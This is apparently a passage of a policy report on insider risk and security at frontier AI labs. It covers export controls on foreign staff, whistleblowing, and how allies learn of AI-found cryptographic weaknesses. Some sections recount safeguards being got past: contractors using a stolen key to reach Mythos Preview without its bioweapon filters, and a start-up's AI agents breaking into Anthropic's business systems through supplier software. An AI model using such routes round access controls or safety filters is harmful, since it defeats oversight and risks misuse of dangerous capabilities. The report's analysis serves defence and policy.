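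OpenAI changed its security commitments and practices in 2025. Its first framework, from December 2023, said a high-risk model might require restricting weights and algorithmic secrets to a short list of named people. The April 2025 version lists a broader set of security controls, including access management and outside security audits, but is less specific about who would lose access. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

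In practice, OpenAI seems to have become stricter. The Financial Times reported that it had moved some of its technology onto computers without an internet connection and required staff to get approval before connecting systems to outside networks. It reportedly sped up this work after DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025. Someone who read only the two frameworks could easily have concluded that OpenAI had become less concerned about insiders.

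### Contractors who used the wrong model

Contractors often work at other companies under looser supervision. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at firms that label its training data had exploited a flaw to get an access key. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

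According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. The contractors took no model weights or customer data.

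SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report from the same month that may describe the same incident. Bloomberg reported that members of an online forum got into Mythos Preview with the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. They worked out where to find the model partly from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a training-data company. They used the model regularly, though apparently not for cyberattacks.

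Anthropic responded quickly, but it needed a tip, so its monitoring evidently hadn't caught the contractors. The incident also shows that an insider can be dangerous without stealing anything. A foreign agent with an access key could use an unreleased model to find software weaknesses, and the limits on outgoing data wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would take only the model's answers.

### The Cathedral intrusion

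In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral broke into some of Anthropic's business systems as part of a programme through which Anthropic lets outsiders test its security and report what they find. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's disbanded cost-cutting body, had founded Cathedral months earlier.

Cathedral said its AI agents reached Anthropic's systems in less than 12 hours. They got in through weaknesses in other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral's draft report says they reached data including salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

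Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of these systems, but said Cathedral never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and attacking a supplier's. Cathedral's claim of hours and Anthropic's claim of days could both be true if Cathedral counted only the successful attempt.

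The companies also disagree about whether Cathedral behaved properly. Anthropic accuses it of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did, and of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice. Reports differ on whether the test was authorised. Cathedral had permission to look for weaknesses, but the companies dispute whether it stayed within that permission.

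An Anthropic spokesperson said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company had cut off access "the same day". That was the day Anthropic noticed the activity, 10 October, two days after Cathedral got in, according to *앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출*, a South Korean news report (서 and 최, 2026). Two days is quick compared with Google's 19 months in the Ding case, but it is four times as long as the AI agents needed to get in.

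서 and 최 report that the intrusion exposed details of about 100 South Korean business accounts, including names, email addresses and spending figures. Anthropic notified the country's privacy regulator on 31 October and its business customers on 7 November. Cathedral has confirmed in writing that it deleted the data.

Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral, a security company valued at $1.4 billion, benefits from the publicity of a famous victim, and Anthropic wants customers to trust it. The evidence is solid where their accounts agree. Outsiders reached internal business records, and neither company says they reached the model weights. The main uncertainty is what the Slack messages contained, because staff might have been discussing a release date or a valuable training method.

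The intrusion came from outside, so it doesn't directly test Anthropic's defences against its own staff. But the stolen records would have been very useful to someone recruiting a spy. Salaries and job offers show who might feel underpaid, and messages show who works on what and perhaps who is unhappy. An official in the Trump administration said that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. Chinese intelligence may well be ahead, since it has had far longer to practise.

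### What outsiders can check

A company's statements about its own security are most believable when they embarrass it. Anthropic gained little from admitting that ASL-3 doesn't cover foreign agents, or that contractors had used Mythos Preview for weeks. It disclosed the contractors' misuse in an August 2026 risk report, which also corrected a mistake that readers of an earlier safety report couldn't have found themselves. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleased that Anthropic had disclosed so much voluntarily, but noted that this judgement assumes the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

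A list of defences is weaker evidence. It may show that a company has thought about a problem, and employees or journalists can sometimes expose false claims in it. But it doesn't show whether staff follow the rules or whether the rules would stop anyone. A lab can truthfully say that it requires two-person approval even if its employees approve every request within seconds.

Anthropic sensibly leaves some details out of its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, and gives the complete version to every full-time employee. The omissions therefore keep information from the public and outside hackers, but not from a foreign agent who works there full-time.

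The law also requires little of the companies. California and New York require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from their internal use of models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan. The European Union's code of practice does require companies that sign it to protect against insider threats and to describe their security measures to EU officials. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

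In that paper, Oscar Delaney and his co-authors propose that labs give regulators a confidential report on insiders. It would include how many people can access the weights, how many can use versions of a model without safety filters, and how many employees the lab has flagged as possible risks. Regulators would learn a good deal from these numbers, but a spy could also use them to decide where to look, so the public would probably never see them.

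Tests could produce evidence that is safer to publish. Anthropic's 2024 plan included hiring outside specialists to play malicious insiders. A lab could report how many of them got a file out and how long the lab took to notice, without describing how they did it. Anthropic has already published a similar result for another defence. It compared an automated attack system with the people it pays to find ways around its biological weapons filters, and the system did at least as well in all 24 comparisons.

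Even good results from a company's own tests leave some doubt, because the company chooses what to test and what to publish. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This is an improvement, but reviewing a report doesn't test security in the way that trying to steal something from an office would.

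### What governments add

Outside auditors are also part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

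The auditors may therefore start work a month before there is a common standard to judge the companies by. The companies will also hire the auditors, which gives an auditor who wants another contract some reason to be lenient. How much the audits reveal about insiders will depend on whether the standards cover personnel and whether auditors can test defences instead of reading descriptions of them. An auditor who could question employees and try to get past the controls would provide much better evidence than anything now public.

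Governments can also investigate people more thoroughly than companies can. For a security clearance, American investigators check the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and travel, and interview people who know them. They can also search intelligence files. But a lab can't get clearances for its researchers on its own, because a government agency normally has to sponsor them for classified work, and people who aren't US citizens are rarely eligible. Clearances don't guarantee loyalty either, since Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes both had them while they were spying.

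Agencies can tell labs about threats the labs cannot see, and the experts who contributed to *AI Security Priorities* wanted more classified intelligence shared with labs. On 8 December 2026 The Washington Post reported that the CIA had started giving leading American AI companies secret briefings through a new internal unit. The Express Tribune's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China’s AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026) summarises the story. The companies reportedly include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, but the Post could not confirm which were taking part or how much the CIA was telling them. The CIA declined to comment.

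The CIA's briefings to AI companies may not do much to catch spies. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes the Post as saying that they cover China's AI work and help American companies keep their lead. A lab's security team would benefit more from knowing which projects Chinese intelligence is asking about, or which consultancies are fronts. The CIA may be sharing that too, but that isn't in the public reports.

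Helping companies compete also appears to break with a long-standing American policy against passing foreign trade secrets to private firms. Officials justified the change by saying that China uses its intelligence services to obtain American technology and pass it to Chinese companies. It will now be harder for American officials to say, as they used to, that their own agencies do not do this.

The briefings give foreign governments another reason to recruit lab employees. An employee who attends them might learn what the CIA knows about a Chinese project, and perhaps enough to guess how the agency found out. That could be worth more to Beijing than a training method. If some of the intelligence came from a Five Eyes partner, the CIA would need that partner's consent under originator control before sharing it with a company.

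## Surveys and workforce data: what suspicion of foreign staff costs

A lab that tried to keep spies out by refusing to hire foreigners, or by keeping them away from its most valuable secrets, would lose many of its best researchers. When Meta launched its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, as Metz and Tan reported in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

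### Who does the research

Labs don't publish figures on where their staff come from, so the best data cover researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the think tank MacroPolo, sorts these researchers by where they took their first degree. China's share rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022.

In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had graduated from Chinese universities, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. MacroPolo put the Chinese and American shares at 75% combined, so the two groups were about equal in size. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, since some of these researchers have become American citizens.

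In *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, Fry and Glennon (2025) followed 1,757 people who earned AI doctorates from top American programmes. Over half were immigrants, and almost 30% came from poorer Asian countries, mainly India and China. Graduates from these countries were more likely than Americans to join a top AI company, often through an internship. A visa rule that blocks internships could therefore reduce the number of researchers a lab can hire years later.

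Immigrants also help start many American AI companies. IFP's *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) finds that 25 of the 42 American companies on a Forbes list of top AI start-ups have at least one immigrant founder.

### Whether they stay

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked up 100 Chinese-educated researchers who worked at American institutions and had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked in China and three were elsewhere. That is close to the historical rate, in which about 90% of Chinese researchers who came for doctorates stayed long term, so years of tension between the two governments seem to have made little difference to whether this group stayed.

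Some of the ten who went back were very productive. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. China benefited from his American training without any theft.

These 100 people were already in the United States by 2019, and the trend among newcomers is worse. Sheehan and Zhuang think a growing share of talented Chinese researchers never leave China. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the net flow of AI authors and inventors into the United States fell by 92% between 2022 and 2025. But the underlying data leave out talent in China, so they are poor evidence about Chinese researchers.

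China can also build strong models without people trained in America. In June 2026 Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution published a study of the 356 researchers behind DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could trace, 145 had only ever worked at Chinese institutions. But 80 had been at an American one, so Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* seems wrong to describe DeepSeek's team as entirely educated in China.

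Most of those 80 now work in China, which Johnston and Zegart treat as America's failure to keep them. But a sample of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company will contain many who returned to China and few who stayed in America. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and checked where they went, so their study is much better evidence of how many leave.

### The China Initiative

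The Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and trade-secret theft by China. Prosecutors also used it against academics who had allegedly hidden Chinese jobs or funding when they applied for American grants. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* reports that prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin.

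The Justice Department never defined what counted as a China Initiative case, so outsiders had to make their own lists. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors had convicted about a quarter of the defendants. That figure makes their record look worse than it was, because some cases were still open and many defendants were alleged hackers in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

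The cases against academics went badly for prosecutors. They charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, with concealing ties to China, and dropped the case a year later after learning that he probably hadn't needed to disclose them. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an academic at the University of Tennessee. A jury convicted Franklin Tao, who worked at the University of Kansas, on four counts, but the trial judge threw out three and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024. Prosecutors charged none of the three with espionage.

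Prosecutors did better against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent. A jury convicted him of tax offences and of lying about his part in a Chinese talent programme. The China Initiative's clearest success in an espionage case was against Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to obtain jet-engine secrets from GE Aviation. A jury convicted him in 2021 of conspiring to commit economic espionage, and he received 20 years in prison.

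Matthew Olsen, who headed the department's national security division, ended the initiative on 23 February 2022. He said that genuine security concerns had driven the cases and that his review had found no racial bias in the decisions to prosecute. But he accepted that grouping the cases under the name "China Initiative" had helped create a harmful perception of bias. He wanted a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

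Olsen may be right about the prosecutors' motives, but a campaign can be unfair without anyone intending it. If investigators examine only the grant forms of people with Chinese connections, they will find mistakes only on those forms. The department's best argument is that Chinese intelligence was targeting American technology, as the Xu case showed, but that is a much stronger reason to pursue Chinese intelligence officers than to prosecute professors over paperwork.

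### What scientists told researchers

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the main survey of the initiative's effects. It reports responses from 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities, collected around the time the initiative ended.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Finds it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier | 86% |
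| Feels unsafe | 72% |
| Has considered leaving the United States | 61% |
| Avoids applying for federal grants | 45% |
| Feels unwelcome | Over a third |

The researchers also tracked scientists' moves using the affiliations on published papers. After 2018, departures of China-born scientists rose by 75%, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to a summary by Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy.

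The survey is good evidence that fear was widespread, but it probably overstates how many people would act on it, because worried scientists had more reason to answer and considering a move is very different from making one. Most China-born scientists still intended to stay. Xie and Lin chaired a research committee of an advocacy group that campaigns on this issue, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023). This doesn't invalidate their results, but a similar survey by someone without that connection would be useful.

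The figures on departures don't rely on self-reported feelings, but the initiative overlapped with the pandemic, visa restrictions and rapid improvement in Chinese research. Any of these could have led people to leave, so the initiative may explain only part of the rise.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines a related campaign by the National Institutes of Health to investigate scientists over their foreign ties. Afterwards, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences, and their work had less impact. In 12 interviews, most scientists said the investigations had hurt their research, and two had lost their funding for several years. Only about half of the interviewees were of Chinese heritage, so the damage evidently reached beyond one ethnic group.

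All of this concerns universities. A researcher at OpenAI doesn't need federal grants and earns far more than a professor, so the effect at labs could be smaller. The evidence from labs is mostly anecdotal. Metz and Tan report that Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. The United States didn't lose a researcher through that move. A Chinese student at Princeton told Nikkei Asia that they were considering a job at ByteDance because they could now do frontier work in China too.

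### Whether nationality is a useful warning sign

People with family in an authoritarian country are easier for its government to threaten. A 2017 Chinese law also requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and an employee who plans to return home has more to lose by refusing. A lab has good reason to consider this when deciding who can copy its model weights.

But almost everyone from such a country is innocent. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees from a high-risk country and 3,000 others, and that one in 500 of the first group and one in 2,000 of the second are foreign agents. The first group would have two agents on average, and the second 1.5. Barring the first group would remove slightly more than half of the agents, but also 998 innocent people, about a quarter of the staff. The foreign intelligence service could then concentrate on recruiting from the other 3,000. Nobody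 knows the real rates, but nationality would have to be a far better predictor than in this example for a ban to make sense.

Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and that he finds it hard to imagine losses from theft being as large as what those researchers contribute. This is a strong argument against excluding them, but a much weaker one against checking the few people who handle model weights, because such checks would lose only a small part of that contribution.

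Some of the evidence for suspecting foreign staff is also weaker than it looks. Metz and Tan call fears about Chinese nationals stealing secrets "not unfounded", but their example is the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, which an outside hacker carried out. There is no public evidence that a Chinese employee helped.

Suspicion can make spies harder to catch. The FBI caught Xu with the help of a Chinese-born GE engineer he had tried to recruit. An employee who expects to lose their job or visa after reporting an approach from Chinese intelligence has good reason to say nothing, and the lab then loses one of its best sources of warning.

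Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes vetting people by their contacts and conduct, with closer checks on those who could do more damage. American arms-export rules already include a test of this kind, which covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. Linwei Ding's months in China and his start-up would have stood out. The test would also flag many people who travel only to visit their parents, so a lab should treat the result as a reason to ask questions, not to dismiss someone.

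### What the law allows

American companies have to follow employment laws that restrict discrimination and export laws that sometimes require them to treat foreigners differently.

| Law | What it restricts | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Treating applicants or employees worse because of their national origin | Has an exception for jobs that legally require a security clearance |
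| Immigration and Nationality Act | Rejecting or dismissing people because of their citizenship status | Protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green-card holders, but not workers on temporary visas |
| Export Administration Regulations | Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner without a required licence, even inside the United States | Green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreigners |
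| California's law on investigative consumer reports | Using an outside firm's report on someone without telling them and getting written permission | The person can request a copy |

A lab can ask whether an applicant may legally work in the United States and whether they need a visa. If the job involves controlled technology, the lab can also ask about citizenship to find out whether it needs an export licence. It generally can't reject a Chinese American citizen because of their ancestry, or tell a green-card holder from China that only citizens may apply. Companies have faced discrimination claims for reading export law too broadly. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle allegations that its export checks discriminated against non-citizens.

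Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is called a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's country. Just Security notes that licence exceptions cover some releases to nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. An employer has to apply for a separate licence for each Chinese national and keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Under the stricter arms-export rules, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A lab might therefore have to exclude them from some tests of whether a model can help build weapons.

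Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, told senators that the California law can also prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the applicant. Under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, agencies may offer labs help with vetting. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation.

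This would protect intelligence sources, but employees couldn't correct errors in evidence they weren't allowed to see. The Gang Chen case shows that even a criminal charge can rest on a misunderstanding, and a private recommendation would get much less scrutiny. A right of appeal to an official who can see the file would make the system more reasonable.

### Two weeks without their own models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that this included Anthropic's own employees. The company stopped its foreign staff, some of whom had presumably helped build the models, from using them. It could not screen its users by nationality, so it also suspended access for all customers.

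The order treated a British engineer the same as a Chinese one. According to DW, Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The order wasn't a response to any reported misconduct by staff.

In a second letter, on 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department withdrew the remaining controls, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Foreign staff therefore lost access to Mythos 5 for about two weeks and to Fable 5 for about 18 days.

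Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* warned that applying the same rule to other labs could make frontier models unprofitable or even illegal to develop, because so many foreigners work on them. "Illegal" probably goes too far, since the government could grant licences. But a lab with 1,000 foreign researchers might have to file 1,000 applications, and even a few months is a long delay in AI development.

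OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, reportedly told staff that the company had argued to the government that leading in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere (The Information, cited in The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic*, 2026). The Information also reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models, until the industry objected.

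It is too early to say whether the episode drove anyone away. Two weeks of lost access probably did little harm to research, but a foreign engineer choosing between London and San Francisco now has to consider that it could happen again.

### Slower research

Compartmentalisation is fairer than excluding foreigners because it applies to everyone, but it can slow everyone down. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that young technicians at Los Alamos, running calculations without knowing what they were for, finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they invented better methods and finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate.

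Secrecy also created a danger at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium. Staff there didn't know how little enriched uranium it takes to start a chain reaction, particularly in water, so they were storing it unsafely. Los Alamos had to send people, including Feynman, to explain the danger. An AI lab could make a similar mistake if the team running a model didn't know what another team had found while testing it.

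These are anecdotes, and the technicians may have sped up partly because they had gained experience. The evidence on secrecy between organisations is more systematic. The economist Daniel Gross studied about 11,000 American patent applications that the government kept secret during the Second World War, and found that secrecy reduced later inventions that built on them. Restricting what staff can share within a lab probably has a similar effect, but nobody outside the labs can say how large it is.

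### Staff who want to report a danger

Leak controls can also discourage employees from reporting safety problems. Someone collecting evidence that a model is dangerous may open files from other teams, save copies and contact an outsider. A spy might do the same things, and monitoring software can't distinguish their motives.

Leopold Aschenbrenner says he lost his job at OpenAI because of this conflict. By his account, he wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and received a formal warning after he shared it with board members. He says a personnel officer called his worry about Chinese espionage racist. OpenAI fired him in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says the information was a safety document he had sent to outside researchers for comment. OpenAI denied that raising security concerns led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't settle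 who is right, but other employees could easily have concluded that complaining was risky.

Contracts have had a similar effect. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading labs wrote in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't protect them well enough, because those laws mostly cover illegal acts and many dangers from AI aren't illegal.

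The law has improved a little since then. Federal law already let employees disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Since January 2026, California has also protected lab employees who report catastrophic risks, and has required large developers to offer an anonymous way to report them internally. But the California protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so other engineers who find a problem might have to rely on weaker general laws.

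Foreign employees have the most to lose from being fired. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after being fired to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Any lab that watches its foreign staff especially closely will therefore discourage reports from a large share of the people who understand its models best.

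## Agreements and rules: how allied governments are told about frontier AI

Allied governments can learn about an American frontier model from intelligence agencies, their own testers, the company that built it, or public sources. The law guarantees them very little of this information. Usually whoever holds it decides whether to share it with an ally, and the ally may not know it exists.

### From a secret source to an allied reader

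Suppose the NSA intercepts messages suggesting that a foreign intelligence service has a source at an American lab. An analyst writes a report, classifies it as Secret or Top Secret, and adds markings that control who may read it. NOFORN bars all foreign readers, including allies. REL TO permits release to a list of countries, so a report marked "REL TO USA, GBR" can go to the British government but not the Canadian government. ORCON, the American marking for originator control, also binds American agencies, so the FBI could not copy an ORCON passage into its own report without the NSA's permission.

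If Britain needs to know about a NOFORN report, a disclosure official has to weigh what the United States would gain by sharing it against what sharing it might reveal about the source. The result is often a shorter version below a "tear line". The text above the line might describe intercepted messages, while the text below it mentions only that a foreign service seems to have an informant at an AI lab. Britain gets the warning but can't judge how good the evidence is.

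An allied government that receives a report may not pass it to a third country without American consent, a rule that goes back to the 1946 US-UK agreement. Governments take such restrictions seriously. In 2010 a British court published seven paragraphs about what American intelligence had told Britain about the treatment of a detainee, Binyam Mohamed, even though American officials had warned that publication could harm intelligence sharing. Parliament later passed a law that stops courts from ordering most such disclosures.

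Only this channel can carry some kinds of information, such as a suspect's name, but few people can read that information. A hospital's network manager has no clearance, so a classified warning helps the hospital only if someone gets permission to write an unclassified version.

### Why a lab's secrets fall outside the agreement

The 1946 agreement covers what the two countries' agencies produce by collecting and decoding foreign communications. The agencies share this by default, although either side may withhold its methods when its special interests require it. The agreement does not cover a lab's training methods or test results.

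The American government often has no claim to it either. Under the presidential order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons data and inventions in patent applications are exceptions. But if a private lab finds a flaw in an encryption method, the NSA generally has to ask the lab to keep quiet.

In 1974 researchers at IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and IBM kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academic cryptographers rediscovered and published it around 1990. A similar secret would probably not last 16 years today, because several labs have models that are good at mathematics.

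Once a lab has told an agency something, other limits apply to sharing it. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. A CAISI official who learned how a model worked would usually need the company's consent before sending the details to AISI.

### Testing agreements

In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before and after release. AISI has voluntary arrangements with both companies and Google DeepMind. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to cooperate, and later that year they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

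When an ally tests a model, its own experts choose the questions and see the answers, which a briefing can't offer. Testing normally reveals little about how the company trained the model, and nothing about models the company doesn't submit. A voluntary arrangement can also fail when an ally most wants it, as happened in 2026 when AISI lost early access to a model.

Countries without such arrangements depend mostly on other countries for information. Canada, Japan and Australia belong to an international network of AI institutes, but it mainly compares testing methods. Membership doesn't entitle them to AISI's results on an unreleased model.

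### Briefings and published reports

A company can brief an allied government directly, which is quick and needs no security clearances, but the company chooses whom to brief and what to omit. *European regulators sidelined on Anthropic superhacking model* (Haeck and Clark, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave dozens of technology companies early access to its Mythos model so that they could repair their systems, but left out many European regulators. Anthropic had a decent reason to start with the companies, since they could fix the software and the regulators could not, but officials responsible for the safety of a country's banks also need time to prepare.

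Safety reports are public, so every government can read them at the same time. They describe test results and safeguards, usually when a company releases a model, and leave out details that would help an attacker. This makes them a poor way to learn about a danger that the company is still keeping secret. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice on safety also send fuller, confidential reports to the EU's AI Office. Britain doesn't receive these because it is no longer an EU member.

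### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies issued a joint public statement on frontier AI. They expected it to change both attack and defence fundamentally within months, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*. They advised organisations to:

- limit unnecessary access and connections to their systems
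- install security updates faster
- deal with old, unsupported systems
- tighten controls on who can log in
- rehearse their response to a breach

Security specialists had been giving most of this advice for years, but the timeline was new. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote, without giving a probability or publishing evidence. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* points out that they also named no AI company. Officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that the rapid progress of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency, a reason the statement did not give.

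A joint warning can include only what all five governments are willing to publish, so it tends to be general. This one is good evidence that the agencies agreed on the danger, but not that they had all seen the same evidence. When they published it, the Commerce Department's licence rule still restricted allied citizens' use of the Anthropic models that had caused much of the concern.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

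Encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA, one of the most common methods, depends on how hard it is to find two large prime numbers when you know only their product. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, so governments have been moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics.

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and one on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason to hide them.

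The companies kept their next discoveries secret. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography that now protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs told the NSA and CAISI, and that private talks with the government had been going on since the summer. Google also reported progress, but less than the other two. The labs thought they could plausibly break the encryption with enough computing power, but they had not done so.

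The New York Times reported on 3 December that, weeks earlier, the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause this research. The agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei gives a similar account and adds that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every lab paused. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA was disputing such accounts. The evidence for the request comes from unnamed sources, although more than one news organisation has reported it.

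The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when three American bodies, including the NSA, announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

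In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies confirmed that they had found the weaknesses, promptly reported them to the US government, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They announced no pause, and argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They did not mention telling any allied government. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the White House and the companies coordinated their messages that day.

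### What allies were told

Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said on 3 December that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He called the discovery new and valid, but would not identify the affected algorithms and referred questions about who had made it to the NSA (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*), in keeping with originator control.

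Whitehouse evidently knew more than the NSA had announced. Anthropic had published research on 30 November about a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the NSA's warning was about that research, but Whitehouse could say it was not. The date the NCSC was told is not public, so it could have been months or hours before everyone else. It is also unclear whether Canada, Australia and New Zealand received the same notice.

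The warning had an unusually easy route to Britain because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, and GCHQ and the NSA have shared secrets about codes since the Second World War. When GCHQ invented a version of RSA in 1973, four years before its public inventors did, it told the NSA but not the public. If a lab instead found that its model could help someone make a biological weapon and told only CAISI, the finding would have no equally well-established route to the British government.

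The rest of Europe seems to have known much less. The European Commission publicly shared the NSA's concerns, Gaveas (2026) reported in *Κομισιόν*. But its officials had to assess the risk and reassure the public without much reliable information, according to a Politico story relayed by Zerkalo.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026). Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected Europeans to get the most important information late and wondered whether anyone would ever publish the algorithms. Matthew Prince, who runs the American internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*), so it may have known more than most allied governments.

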